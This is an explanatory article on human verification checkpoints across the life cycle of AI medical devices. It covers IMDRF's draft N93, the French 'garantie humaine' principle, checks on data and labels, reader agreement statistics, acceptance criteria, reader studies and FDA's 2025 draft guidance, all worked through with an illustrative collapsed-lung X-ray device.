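# Human verification checkpoints across the life cycle of AI medical devices

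## What is a human verification checkpoint?

An AI medical device is a product that uses artificial intelligence for a medical purpose, such as finding a fracture on an X-ray, estimating a patient's risk of sepsis or working out an insulin dose. These devices usually rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from example data instead of following rules that engineers wrote. They can fail because the training data leaves out some kinds of patient, the tests are too easy, the hospital connects the device to unsuitable equipment, clinicians misread the output, or an update breaks something that used to work. People therefore check these devices at several points between the first collection of data and when they are retired.

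The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators try to align their approaches, distinguishes a device from the model inside it. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), also numbered N93, defines a model as a mathematical construct that a training algorithm has learned from data and that produces a prediction from new input. The device is the whole product, which contains one or more models. The difference matters for checking because an accurate model can be part of a faulty device, such as one that attaches a correct prediction to the wrong patient's file.

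The manufacturer and the deployer share the checking, and neither can do all of it alone. The manufacturer is the company legally responsible for the device (the "provider" in the EU's AI Act). The deployer is the hospital, clinic or other body that uses the device. IMDRF notes that the manufacturer has the legal duty to monitor a device on the market, but in practice may depend on the deployer for much of the data.

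### An example device

Take an invented device that flags suspected collapsed lung on chest X-rays. A radiologist also reads every image. The hospital takes 1,000 of these X-rays a week, and 20 of them show the condition. The device has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the images with a collapsed lung, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it leaves 95% of the other images unflagged. All these figures are illustrative. They give the following week:

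| Illustrative weekly counts | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No collapsed lung | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Most of the flags, 49 out of 67, are wrong, which surprises people who have just heard "95% specificity". This happens because the condition is rare. The 5% of wrongly flagged images comes from the 980 without a collapsed lung, and only 20 images show one, of which 90%, or 18, are flagged. An unflagged image is very probably free of collapsed lung, since only 2 of the 933 show one.

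### The five parts of a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a point in the life cycle where a named person compares a result with a stated criterion, can stop or change what follows, and records the decision. It has five parts: the item checked, the person, the criterion, the power to stop or change what follows, and the record. The word "checkpoint" does not appear in IMDRF's draft N93, but material for each part is scattered through it. A check can seem adequate with one part missing, and the example device shows what then goes wrong.

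Suppose a senior radiologist reviews all 67 of the device's flags every Friday. She will learn the exact number of false alarms but nothing about missed cases, because the 2 misses are among the 933 images she does not open. If she also reviewed a random sample of 50 unflagged images a week, she would see a missed case in only about one week in ten, on these illustrative figures. "We review the AI's output every week" accurately describes both arrangements, so the hospital has to specify which images are reviewed, from which machines, and under which software version.

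Each check has to be assigned to a specific person with the knowledge it requires. If it is assigned to a whole department, each member may assume that a colleague has done it. A radiologist can judge whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, but a data scientist is more likely to notice that images of the same patient are in both the training data and the test data. IMDRF considers trained professionals, such as domain experts and data scientists, best suited to data cleaning (correcting or removing bad records) because careless cleaning can introduce bias.

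A bad criterion is harder to spot. Suppose the hospital accepts any device that gives the right answer on at least 94% of images. The example device passes with 949 right answers in 1,000. A device that never flags anything also passes, because it is right on the 980 images without the condition and scores 98%. Yet it misses all 20 patients who have the condition. Accuracy is the first entry in IMDRF's list of common metrics, but on its own it is close to useless for a rare condition. The hospital could distinguish the two devices by setting separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity. Timing also matters. IMDRF puts acceptance criteria and thresholds in the planning step, before any results exist. A team that picks its criterion afterwards can nearly always find one that its device meets.

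A checkpoint also includes the power to stop or change what follows. IMDRF discusses this power at two levels: clinicians should, where applicable, be able to override the device's output on a patient, and the surrounding software should allow a return to an earlier version after a fault or a recall. If the hospital buys new X-ray equipment and false alarms double, from an illustrative 49 a week to 98, they will continue if the person who notices can only email the supplier. A check can also come too late to change what follows. A radiologist who opens an image after ward staff have acted on the flag can correct the report but cannot undo the treatment.

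The record can reveal problems that individual reviewers might miss. Suppose ten radiologists share the 1,000 images, and each normally rejects about five false alarms a week. If the total doubles, each rejects about ten, which any one of them could put down to a bad week. The change is obvious only to somebody who can add up everyone's rejections. IMDRF suggests that logs hold the device's inputs and outputs, the time, the user's actions and the model version. It also describes a case that nobody could detect without such logs, in which clinicians keep overriding a device whose technical monitoring looks normal. In IMDRF's view, the manufacturer may then want to investigate how the device fits into clinical work.

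A check with all five parts can still fail, because the person can be wrong. A radiologist may follow the device over her own reading, which is called automation bias. IMDRF lists this among the risks of human-AI interaction, along with verification fatigue and the gradual loss of clinical knowledge through over-reliance. It warns that such risks may develop over time and go unnoticed in testing or early use. The five parts are therefore a minimum, but they make it possible to find out whether a check works, which is much harder with an informal look at the output.

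### From "garantie humaine" to "human warranty"

The idea that people should supervise medical AI at more than one point owes much to a French debate. David Gruson originated the principle of *garantie humaine*, or "human guarantee", and recounts its history in the interview *Vers la régulation de l'intelligence artificielle par la garantie humaine*. France's national ethics committee, the CCNE, took a similar position in *Avis 129* (2018), as the country prepared to revise its bioethics law. The first safeguard in its chapter on digital technology and health was guaranteed human supervision of every use of digital tools in a patient's care, as the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported in *Le CCNE se méfie de l'intelligence artificielle*. The committee also wanted patients to know in advance about any use of AI.

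Article 11 of the bioethics bill then included the term *garantie humaine*, under which patients would learn that an algorithm had processed their data and a human would intervene in the AI's operation.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought the idea to an international audience in 2021 with its guidance *Ethics & Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises the guidance as six tenets plus recommendations on governance. The English term in it is "human warranty", a near-literal translation of the French. According to the passage reproduced on ICTworks, a website on technology for international development, patients and clinicians should help evaluate the technology during development and deployment, and regulatory principles should apply "upstream and downstream of the algorithm by establishing points of human supervision".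 For the example device, upstream would include the choice of training X-rays and the tests before release, while downstream would include the radiologist's own reading and any later review of the results.

The passage describes a checkpoint, but an incomplete one. It gives the places and the kinds of people, but no criterion or record, and it does not specify what the supervisor may do on finding a fault. A French thesis, *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé*, reached a similar conclusion from seven interviews with designers of AI tools and health professionals: the principle is necessary but insufficient, above all on the question of who is responsible. Seven interviews are a thin basis for a general conclusion, though the gap is visible in the wording. French parliamentarians have since been fairly dismissive of how their own 2021 bioethics law treats AI. Leseul, Berthet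 and colleagues (2026), in *L'évaluation de l'application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021*, write that the law's attention to AI was still in its infancy and point to the broader European rules of 2024, which call for human control, traceability and continuous monitoring.

### Eight steps from planning to sunsetting

IMDRF's draft N93 divides the life cycle into eight steps, whereas WHO refers to two sides of an algorithm. The draft builds on the ten principles of good machine learning practice that IMDRF (2025) had already finalized. It also resembles an earlier concept from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Tazbaz and Nicol describe that concept for the agency in *A Lifecycle Management Approach toward Delivering Safe, Effective AI-enabled Health Care*, and four of its phases have nearly the same names as steps in the draft.

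In planning and design, the manufacturer defines the intended use and asks whether the job needs an AI model at all, since a simple rules-based program may do it with less risk. The manufacturer also plans the acceptance criteria, later monitoring and how to return to an earlier version. In data collection and management, the data should represent the intended patients, equipment and sites, because X-ray machines as well as patients can differ between hospitals. The manufacturer records where each piece of data came from and how it was changed, so that errors can be traced to their source. In model building and tuning, developers choose the type of model and the measures of success and justify both. If they build on another company's general-purpose model, they also assess that supplier and learn about the model's limits as far as they can.

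The fourth step, verification and validation, includes the largest share of testing before release. Verification confirms that the device meets its specification, and validation confirms that it serves its intended use. IMDRF calls for data independent of the training data, deliberate attempts to make the model fail and, where the device supports a clinician's decision, study designs that measure how the clinician and device perform together. Someone then has to decide whether the measured performance is good enough. IMDRF gives no numbers for this decision but names considerations: how serious the condition is, whether a later stage in the workflow can catch errors, and how directly the output leads to treatment.

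The example device shows why a single number would not work. At 90% sensitivity, it misses an illustrative 2 collapsed lungs a week. A radiologist who reads every image could catch both misses, but in a hospital where nobody looked at unflagged images until the next morning, 2 patients a week would be left waiting with a collapsed lung.

Deployment runs from the regulator's authorisation to first use. Staff install the device, train its users and confirm that it works with local equipment and local data. IMDRF suggests releasing it at a few sites first, so that problems come up while they are still small. The draft then splits the device's working life into two easily confused steps. Operations and monitoring is the continuous, often automatic logging, alerting and handling of incidents. Real-world performance evaluation uses those data in structured studies to answer a particular question,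 such as whether the device does worse for one group of patients or at one site. Both steps are concerned with drift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that can make an unchanged model less accurate.

The last step is sunsetting, the controlled withdrawal of the device, whose importance for safety is easy to forget. Users need a timetable, the reasons for the withdrawal and, where possible, an alternative. The manufacturer has to keep data that later investigators may need. A hospital used to the example device's 18 correct flags a week has to know the date they will stop.

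The steps do not always run in order. In an example from IMDRF, a manufacturer finds incidents or drift in an evaluation after release and goes from step seven back to planning, then directly to verification and validation. The manufacturer may then issue a new label or measure performance again without changing the model.

IMDRF calls human oversight essential throughout this cycle and counts patients and lay users, as well as clinicians, among the overseers. During design, they can help show whether users will be able to interpret the output, override it or interrupt the automation. During development, clinicians can label data, look for bias and judge whether the model makes clinical sense. After release, people can look for declining performance and unexpected kinds of failure. These tasks are sensible, but IMDRF presents nearly all of them as things that can help or that manufacturers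 may consider. It never requires a particular person to approve a particular result before the next step begins. A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft in good faith, involve people at every stage and still have few checkpoints in the full sense.

That looseness is partly deliberate. IMDRF states in the draft that the document is neither regulation nor guidance and does not interpret any country's law. IMDRF also wrote it for manufacturers. The page for its *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled* working group lists people from regulators, health ministries and companies such as GE Healthcare, Philips and Medtronic, but nobody from a hospital, which probably helps explain why the deployer's side is less developed.

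The text may also change. IMDRF's *Outcome Statement* (2026) records the decision in March to publish the draft for a 90-day consultation. The consultation ran from 11 April to 11 July, and IMDRF (2026) said it would consider the comments before finalising the document. In early September, IMDRF's list of documents did not include a final version, and the newest technical document on it was dated 6 August.

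### Control of the model and control of its use

In medical AI, the phrase "a human in the loop" covers two different jobs. *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), separates them. One person controls what the model learns by deciding which trained version of it goes into clinical use. Another controls the device while it is in use on a patient, for example with an override or an emergency stop. A device can have the second kind of control without the first. If a model keeps learning by itself after installation, a clinician can still reject every output, but nobody approves each new version.

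In an example from RAPS, a hospital that uses an AI to predict sepsis begins to record two more blood values, procalcitonin and IL-6, and trains its local copy of the model on them. This is allowed because the manufacturer has already shown that these values work as inputs and has set a procedure for the change. The people who run that training are controlling the model, while a doctor who disregards a sepsis warning for one patient is controlling its use. In some arrangements, the hospital can also control the model by returning it to an earlier state or to the factory version.

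The two jobs call for different checkpoints. For the radiologist using the example device, the item is one X-ray, the criterion is her own reading of it, and she has a few minutes at most. For the person who approves a new version, the item is a set of test results from many patients, and the criterion is a minimum sensitivity and specificity. Neither checkpoint can replace the other. If the radiologist correctly rejects all 49 illustrative false alarms this week, she spares those patients a wrong diagnosis, but the device will produce about 49 more next week. Only someone who controls the model can reduce that number, and that person won't see this week's patients in time to help them.

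## What should people check in the data and the labels?

A fault in the training data can make a device worse, and a fault in the test data can hide this or make a good device look bad. Suppose the manufacturer of the example device collects old chest X-rays from several hospitals and keeps 10,000 of them for testing. In this test set, 200 images (2%) show a collapsed lung, the same share as in the hospital's weekly images. These and all later figures for the device are illustrative.

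### Checks on the data

IMDRF asks manufacturers to set their inclusion and exclusion criteria before they collect data or analyse existing data. These criteria matter a great deal for collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. If the team includes X-rays taken after the drain went in, the model may learn to recognise the tube and score well on test images that also show tubes. But the patients who need the device have no drain yet. A chest radiologist would probably think of this, but a data scientist who sees only files and labels might not. Setting the criteria in advance also stops the team from dropping difficult images after seeing the model's score.

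To check coverage of patients, sites and equipment, the team should count the collapsed lungs in each group rather than the images. If 5% of the test images come from portable machines, the team has 500 portable X-rays, but only about 10 of them show a collapsed lung. A device with a sensitivity of only 70% on portable X-rays would still have about a 15% chance of finding at least 9 of those 10, and so of looking as good there as elsewhere. IMDRF suggests drawing on several data sources to fill such gaps. It wants manufacturers to tell users about any gaps that remain and to consider remedies such as extra local testing.

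Data cleaning can be too thorough. The images that a team removes as blurred or badly exposed may be the ones on which the device would fail, and hospitals will keep producing such images. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Only 1,813 of their 1,958 test photographs were good enough to grade fully, and their accuracy figures for retinopathy cover only those. That is reasonable for comparing graders, but a clinic also has to deal with the other 7% of photographs. IMDRF asks for written cleaning procedures, with thresholds at which cleaning stops and limits on how far anyone may correct a record. It also asks that the cleaned data resemble what the model will meet in use.

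Records of where the data and labels came from and how they were processed have to be detailed enough to reveal small changes. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) wanted to use existing expert labels for some reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays. The labels belonged to earlier versions of the reports and did not always match the current text, so the team labelled its selection again. Shrinking images can also remove important detail. According to Krause and colleagues, a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, often an early sign of retinopathy) may fill one pixel or less in an image of 299 by 299 pixels, but about 6.8 pixels at 779 by 779. The edge of a collapsed lung is also a thin line, so without a record of how far the X-rays were shrunk, reviewers cannot tell whether the model had the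 information it needed.

Teams also alter real images, or generate artificial ones, to enlarge a dataset. Whether an alteration is harmless depends on the task. Krause and colleagues randomly mirrored retinal photographs during training. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, turned mirroring off when training a model to detect an enlarged heart, because mirroring puts the heart on the wrong side. IMDRF suggests tagging synthetic data when they are created, so that people can still tell them from data about real patients. Synthetic data can work well in training. Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026), in *RadAnnotate*, trained models to annotate radiology reports. Models trained only on synthetic reports came within 1 to 2 points of those trained on real ones on the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false findings.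 IMDRF is more doubtful about using synthetic data in validation, where they may not be an adequate substitute for human data.

Teams should not test a device on data it learned from. One patient may have several X-rays, so teams have to split the data by patient, not by image. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues did this with 2,072 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. But they started from a model already trained on seven collections, including MIMIC-CXR, so some of their test patients may have been in that model's training data, though with different labels. The effect on the score could be small, but a team that checks only its own files would miss the overlap. The word "validation" can also cause confusion, because machine-learning engineers often use it to mean tuning a model. IMDRF advises against this use in device development.

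FDA's non-binding draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers some of the same topics. According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, FDA asks for details of collection, the reference standard, annotation, storage and independence for both training and test data. IMDRF names suitable people for only some of this work, chiefly cleaning and labelling. The sign-offs below are one workable arrangement for the example device, and neither FDA nor IMDRF requires them.

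| Check | Illustrative criterion | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion criteria | Dated before collection; no X-rays from after a chest drain went in | Chest radiologist |
| Coverage | At least 50 collapsed lungs from each type of X-ray machine | Chest radiologist and statistician |
| Cleaning | At most 2% of images removed, with a reason for each | Data scientist, plus a radiologist for "unreadable" images |
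| Origin and transformation | A path from every image back to its hospital, machine and original file | Data manager |
| Synthetic data | A tag from the moment of creation; none in the test set | Data scientist |
| Separation | No patient in both sets, including the training data of any bought-in model | Data scientist outside the training team |

### Who decides the right answer?

Each test image also needs a label that gives the right answer. Together, the labels form the reference standard, which is the best available judgement of the truth. The manufacturer scores the device against this standard.

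The simplest way to label images is to have one reader do it. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* used a consultant ophthalmologist with over fifteen years' experience, who graded every image without seeing the AI's output. This kept the device from influencing its own reference standard, but with a single reader nobody can find out how often the reader is wrong. Several readers can vote instead, as three radiologists did for *Multi-Stage Cascaded Deep Learning-Based Model for Acute Aortic Syndrome Detection*. Alternatively, two readers can work separately and a senior colleague can settle their disagreements. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a Liberian study, used this method.

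Graders can also discuss a case until they agree. Krause and colleagues tested this with three retina specialists, who graded photographs independently and then discussed every image on which they differed until they reached a consensus. Measured against that consensus, each specialist's initial grades identified 74% to 82% of the cases of moderate or worse retinopathy, with a specificity of about 99%. A majority vote of the three identified 88% of the 210 cases, and the specialists found the other 25 only through discussion.

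Some of the disagreements came from dust spots and lens artefacts that looked like disease. Others arose because specialists applied the rules differently. When assessing swelling at the centre of the retina, some counted fatty deposits up to twice as far away as the protocol allowed. Readers can settle such differences beforehand in a calibration session on the definition of each finding, as the ten readers in *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* did. In that study, experienced radiographers could label bone findings, but only board-certified radiologists labelled chest images, which would be a sensible rule for the example device as well.

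The retina specialists discussed only the images on which they disagreed, so a case that all three had missed stayed in the reference standard as healthy. A later test result can reveal such cases. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, laboratory examination of tissue confirmed the cancers, but the benign cases needed only the agreement of two radiologists. The equivalent for collapsed lung would be a CT scan soon after the X-ray. But doctors order CT for only some patients, often the sicker or more puzzling ones, so a test set of these patients would not resemble the hospital's ordinary X-rays.

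Whatever the method, the team should measure how well its readers agree before they confer. Percentage agreement flatters them when the condition is rare, because two readers who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which the readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them answers "yes". A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two radiologists read 100 X-rays and each marks 10 as collapsed lung. Both mark the same 6, each marks 4 that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 86. They agree on 92 images, so p_o is 0.92. By chance they would both answer "yes" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the images and both "no" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56,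 which indicates much weaker agreement than the 92% suggests.

Published agreement values vary widely with the task. The three radiologists in the aortic study reached 0.92. In *Beyond Cancer Detection*, five experienced breast radiologists reached only 0.54 and 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two readers) for two mammogram features, before they met to agree on the labels. Low agreement is a reason to stop and rewrite the definitions. Readers can also agree on the same mistake, so high agreement does not prove that the labels are right.

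### How reader errors change the score

Suppose one reader with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% sets the reference standard for the 10,000 test images. That is a very good reader. She marks 190 of the 200 collapsed lungs, but she also marks 1% of the other 9,800 images, which is 98. Her reference standard therefore has 288 positives, about a third of them false. If her errors and the device's are independent, the device flags 90% of the 190 real cases and 5% of the 98 false ones:

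(0.90 × 190 + 0.05 × 98) / 288 = 175.9 / 288 ≈ 61%

The device still finds 90% of collapsed lungs, but its sensitivity measured against the labels is only 61%, and the manufacturer might spend months looking for a fault in the device when the errors are in the labels. Measured specificity stays close to 95%, because the 10 cases the reader missed are a tiny share of the more than 9,700 cases labelled negative.

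Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in simulations of 10,000 cases, reported in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. When 10% of patients had the disease and the labels had a specificity of 90%, a perfect device appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53%. (The abstract gives the label specificity as 95%, but the results section and the arithmetic support 90%, which produces 900 false positives alongside 1,000 real ones.) When 90% of patients had the disease, missed cases in the labels instead lowered the device's apparent specificity.

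Now let three such readers vote. At least two of them mark a real case with probability 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 0.993, and a healthy image with probability 0.01³ + 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 ≈ 0.0003. The reference standard then has about 198.6 real positives and 2.9 false ones:

(0.90 × 198.6 + 0.05 × 2.9) / 201.5 ≈ 89%

The gain is so large because the calculation assumes that the readers err independently. But they have similar training and are looking at the same image, so all three can mistake a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung. If half of each reader's false positives are on images that all three misread, 49 of them remain after the vote and the measured sensitivity is only about 73%. If the readers share all their errors, the vote is no better than one reader, and the measured sensitivity falls back to 61%.

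The retina specialists' majority vote had a sensitivity of 88%, very close to the roughly 87% expected if their errors were independent. This seems reassuring, but the vote was judged against the specialists' own consensus, so a case that all three missed could not count as an error.

The device may also make the same errors as the readers. If it also flags those 49 skin folds, its measured sensitivity rises to about 92%, above the true figure, because the test counts the shared mistakes as correct answers. This is most likely when the training labels have the same faults as the test labels. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that such models can look accurate in testing and then fail in real use.

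### Labels taken from written reports

Paying three radiologists to read 10,000 images is expensive, so many developers take their labels from the reports that radiologists wrote when the images were taken. But a radiologist writes a report to answer a question about one patient on one day, and may leave out an old or unimportant finding.

Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues compared MIMIC-CXR's labels, which are drawn from radiology reports, with radiologists' own readings of 2,160 studies. The radiologists found an enlarged heart in 1,080 studies, but the labels were positive for only 14 of those. Agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.011). The report ruled out an enlarged heart in only 55 of the 1,066 missed cases and did not mention it in the other 1,011. The sample was unusual because 1,998 of the 2,160 studies had the label "No Finding", so the 99% miss rate can't be assumed to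 hold for MIMIC-CXR as a whole. In the same sample, the labels for fluid around the lungs agreed better with the radiologists' readings, but agreement was still poor (kappa 0.319).

Fytas and colleagues used a more varied set of 650 X-rays from Cambridge. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without the reports and, separately, the reports without the images. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Across 12 conditions, 59% of the labels that were positive from the images were negative from the reports, and 40% of those that were positive from the reports were negative from the images. For consolidation (air spaces in the lung filled with fluid or other material), the two radiologists agreed almost perfectly with each other on the report labels (kappa 0.94), but the report labels matched the image labels much less closely (kappa about 0.22).

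The image labels can be wrong. Readers of the images had no clinical history, which radiologists normally use to tell one cause of a shadow from another, and their kappa on partial lung collapse was just 0.15. Still, the choice of labels can determine which product ranks first. When Fytas and colleagues ranked one family of fine-tuned models on partial lung collapse, the rankings by image labels and by report labels were nearly unrelated (correlation about 0.21). The person who signs off the labels therefore has to state where the labels came from and why that source suits the intended use. The example device flags what is visible on an X-ray, so its test labels should come from people who have looked at the X-ray.

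### Labels written by AI

Language models can now extract labels from reports. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old OpenAI model, got 98.6% of 61,488 test labels right for X-rays of the arm and shoulder. This kind of average, like a device's overall accuracy, can hide failure on a rare finding.

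People usually audit only a small share of the labels that a language model extracts from reports. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 24,434 chest CT reports for 18 abnormalities, producing 439,812 labels. Radiologists checked every label on 100 random reports, or 0.4% of the total. They also reviewed 200 labels that differed from the dataset's existing ones. Excluding the few cases where both labels were acceptable, they preferred GPT-5.4's label in 72 of 97 general disagreements and in 91 of 99 about enlarged lymph nodes, so the new labels are probably better than the old ones.

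The audit could still miss many errors. The two sets of labels differed in 3.6% of cases, or roughly 16,000 labels, and the radiologists saw only 200 of these. They could find an error common to both sets only in the 100 random reports, which is a small sample for a rare finding. If a finding occurs in 2% of reports, a random 100 will contain two examples on average and none about 13% of the time. Yamagishi and colleagues also let three language models vote, which raised the F1 score on those 100 reports from 95.1% to 96.0%. But two of the three were versions of GPT-5.4, so they may well make the same mistakes.

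A bigger gap is that the radiologists checked the labels against the reports, not the scans, as Yamagishi and colleagues acknowledge. They instructed GPT-5.4 to mark a finding as absent if the report didn't mention it. In MIMIC-CXR, 95% of the missed enlarged hearts were missed because the report omitted them, and a reviewer who checked the labels perfectly against the reports would have approved all of those labels.

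Shetty and colleagues use the AI's confidence to choose which reports experts check. Their system can annotate 55% to 90% of reports by itself and sends the remaining 10% to 45% to experts. That is far more than 0.4%, but it leaves out the errors that the AI makes with high confidence. Human annotators have sometimes been supervised much more closely. In *Development of a deep learning model to automatically localize anatomic landmarks*, four people with undergraduate anatomy training marked up frames of ultrasound video, and expert physicians reviewed all of their work.

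The manufacturer of the example device could focus its audit on the positive labels. Suppose an AI labels the 10,000 test images from their reports with the same 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity as the single reader. A radiologist then checks the images behind all 288 positive labels, less than 3% of the test set, and removes the 98 false ones. The device flags 171 of the remaining 190, so its measured sensitivity returns to 90%. The 10 cases that the AI missed are still among the 9,712 negative labels, and a random check of 500 of these would have only about a 40% chance of finding any of them. If they are faint cases that the device also misses, its true sensitivity is 171 out of 200, or about 86%. The team would need evidence from outside the reports, such as later CT scans, to discover this.

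## What should people check before a release and before each update?

With the data and labels in order, the manufacturer can find out whether the device is good enough to release. It can do so in seven steps, in this order:

1. Freeze the model and everything else that affects its output.
2. Fix the acceptance criteria in writing, if the plan has not already done so.
3. Test the device once on independent data.
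4. Try to make it fail.
5. Test clinicians working with it.
6. Test whether users understand it and can operate it.
7. Judge whether the performance suffices for the intended use.

Freezing the example device means fixing the step that shrinks the X-rays and the threshold at which a suspicion score becomes a flag. A lower threshold raises sensitivity but produces more false alarms, so a team that can change it after the test can make either the sensitivity or the false-alarm rate look good.

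Freezing also limits how many versions the team can try on the test set. Suppose the test set contains 200 collapsed lungs and the manufacturer requires the device to find 180 of them, or 90%. A version with a true detection rate of only 86% would reach 180 by luck about 6% of the time. If the team tries ten such versions on the same images, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 46%. The true chance is probably lower, since versions of one model tend to miss the same images, but it is still far above 6%.

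### Setting the acceptance criteria

Acceptance criteria should come from what the device has to do. Lenz, a medical device regulation expert, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that manufacturers derive the criteria from "design inputs", the written requirements for the device. Suppose the hospital's radiologists can handle at most 60 false alarms a week. The device may then wrongly flag about 6% of the 980 weekly X-rays without a collapsed lung, so the minimum specificity is 94%. A team that starts from the model's score instead will usually set a criterion slightly below that score.

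A team that sets a minimum sensitivity also needs a rule to account for chance. If the device finds 180 of 200 collapsed lungs, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true sensitivities reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 85% to 93%. A cautious team might require the lower end to be at least 85%. It would then also have to name the formula, because the lower end is 85.06% by Wilson's method and 84.98% by the Clopper-Pearson method, so the same device would pass by the first method and fail by the second.

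The manufacturer of the example device chooses simpler criteria. Measured sensitivity must be at least 90% overall and at least 85% in each named patient group, and specificity must be at least 94%. The test set must include at least 50 collapsed lungs from each group.

### Trying to make the device fail

The test on independent data gives the main performance figures, and stress tests identify conditions under which the device fails. For the example device, the team might try underexposed images, skin folds, an X-ray taken from the side and an X-ray of a child. For each failure, the team needs to decide whether to improve the model, block that kind of image or warn the users. Blocking is often the safest choice for an X-ray taken from the side, provided that the device reports that it has not analysed the image. If it just leaves the image unflagged, a busy doctor may take that for a negative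 result.

These tests use stored images. Medical Device Network (2025) reported that many AI devices on the US market were evaluated mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks. FDA said such methods help establish a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing clinical conditions.

### Testing the clinician and the device together

Good test scores are of little use if radiologists ignore the device's correct flags or believe its wrong ones. A multi-reader study measures how the device affects clinicians' readings. The same clinicians read the same cases twice, once with the device and once without, so differences in reader skill or case difficulty don't bias the comparison. The two readings are usually weeks apart so that the readers have time to forget the images. Half of the readers start with the device and half without it.

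Suppose ten radiologists each read 200 X-rays, of which 100 show a collapsed lung. On average, they find 80 of the collapsed lungs alone and 88 with the device. With the device, the average reader finds 12 cases that she missed alone but misses 4 that she found alone, perhaps because the device did not flag them and she looked less carefully. If she had kept all 80 and accepted every correct flag, she would have found about 98, because a device with 90% sensitivity should catch 18 of the 20 that she missed. This assumes that the device detects the cases she missed as well as it detects the others, which is optimistic. The study therefore gives the manufacturer a reason to examine how the device presents its flags, as well as the model.

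The analysis has to allow for differences between readers. With ten readers and 100 collapsed lungs, treating the 1,000 pairs of readings as independent would put the gain between about 5.6 and 10.4 percentage points. But if the individual readers' gains have a standard deviation of 6 points, the interval for radiologists in general is about 3.7 to 12.3 points, and allowing for the choice of cases widens it further. Adding images can narrow the interval, but it can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few readers.

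The study should also measure false alarms, since readers can raise their sensitivity just by calling more images abnormal. The setting is also artificial, because half of the study images show a collapsed lung, compared with 2% in the hospital, and the readers know that no patient depends on their answer. A good result is evidence that the device can help attentive radiologists, but they may behave differently on a night shift.

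### Usability and the final judgement

In a usability test, representative users carry out realistic tasks with the final interface while an observer records mistakes in operating the device or understanding its output. In the example device, a blank result might mean that the device found nothing or that it could not read the file. If 10% of users confuse the two, a test with 15 users has about a 79% chance of revealing the confusion. For a mistake that 1% of users make, the chance is only 14%. Because a small test can easily miss rare mistakes, the team should list the most dangerous ones beforehand and redesign the interface to prevent them.

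The last step requires judgement, even though the criteria are numbers, because a device can meet all of them and still fail a stress test in a way that nobody foresaw when writing them. In the example, a senior radiologist from outside the development team could make the decision with a statistician's advice. She needs the authority to refuse, and she should record which known weaknesses she accepted and why. If a device fails a criterion, the honest options are to improve it or narrow its intended use before testing again. Rewriting the criterion is nearly always easier, so it matters when the criterion was written.

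### FDA's 2025 draft guidance

FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers many of the same topics by recommending what a manufacturer should include in its application. The application should describe the device, its user interface and its labelling, and include a risk assessment, details of data management and model development, and the validation results. It should also cover performance monitoring and cybersecurity and include a summary for the public. The guidance has appendices on performance validation and usability, and an example of a model card, which is a short summary of a model and its performance.

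The FDA wants evidence on whether a device similarly benefits all relevant demographic groups, such as those defined by race, ethnicity, sex and age. The law firm DLA Piper lists similar priorities in *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025): transparency, bias, data quality, human factors, change management and cybersecurity.

The draft is not a complete checklist, because FDA refers manufacturers to its other guidance for further requirements and adjusts the testing to the risk. The requirements also depend on the type of application. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through the 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices. On this route, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on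 the market. The older device need not use AI, provided that the new device's AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Showing equivalence does not show that patients will do better with the device than without it.

The draft was still not final in October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, which is for documents that the agency publishes if resources permit. FDA has since made finalising the draft one of its top priorities for the following twelve months, along with writing draft guidance on generative AI, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

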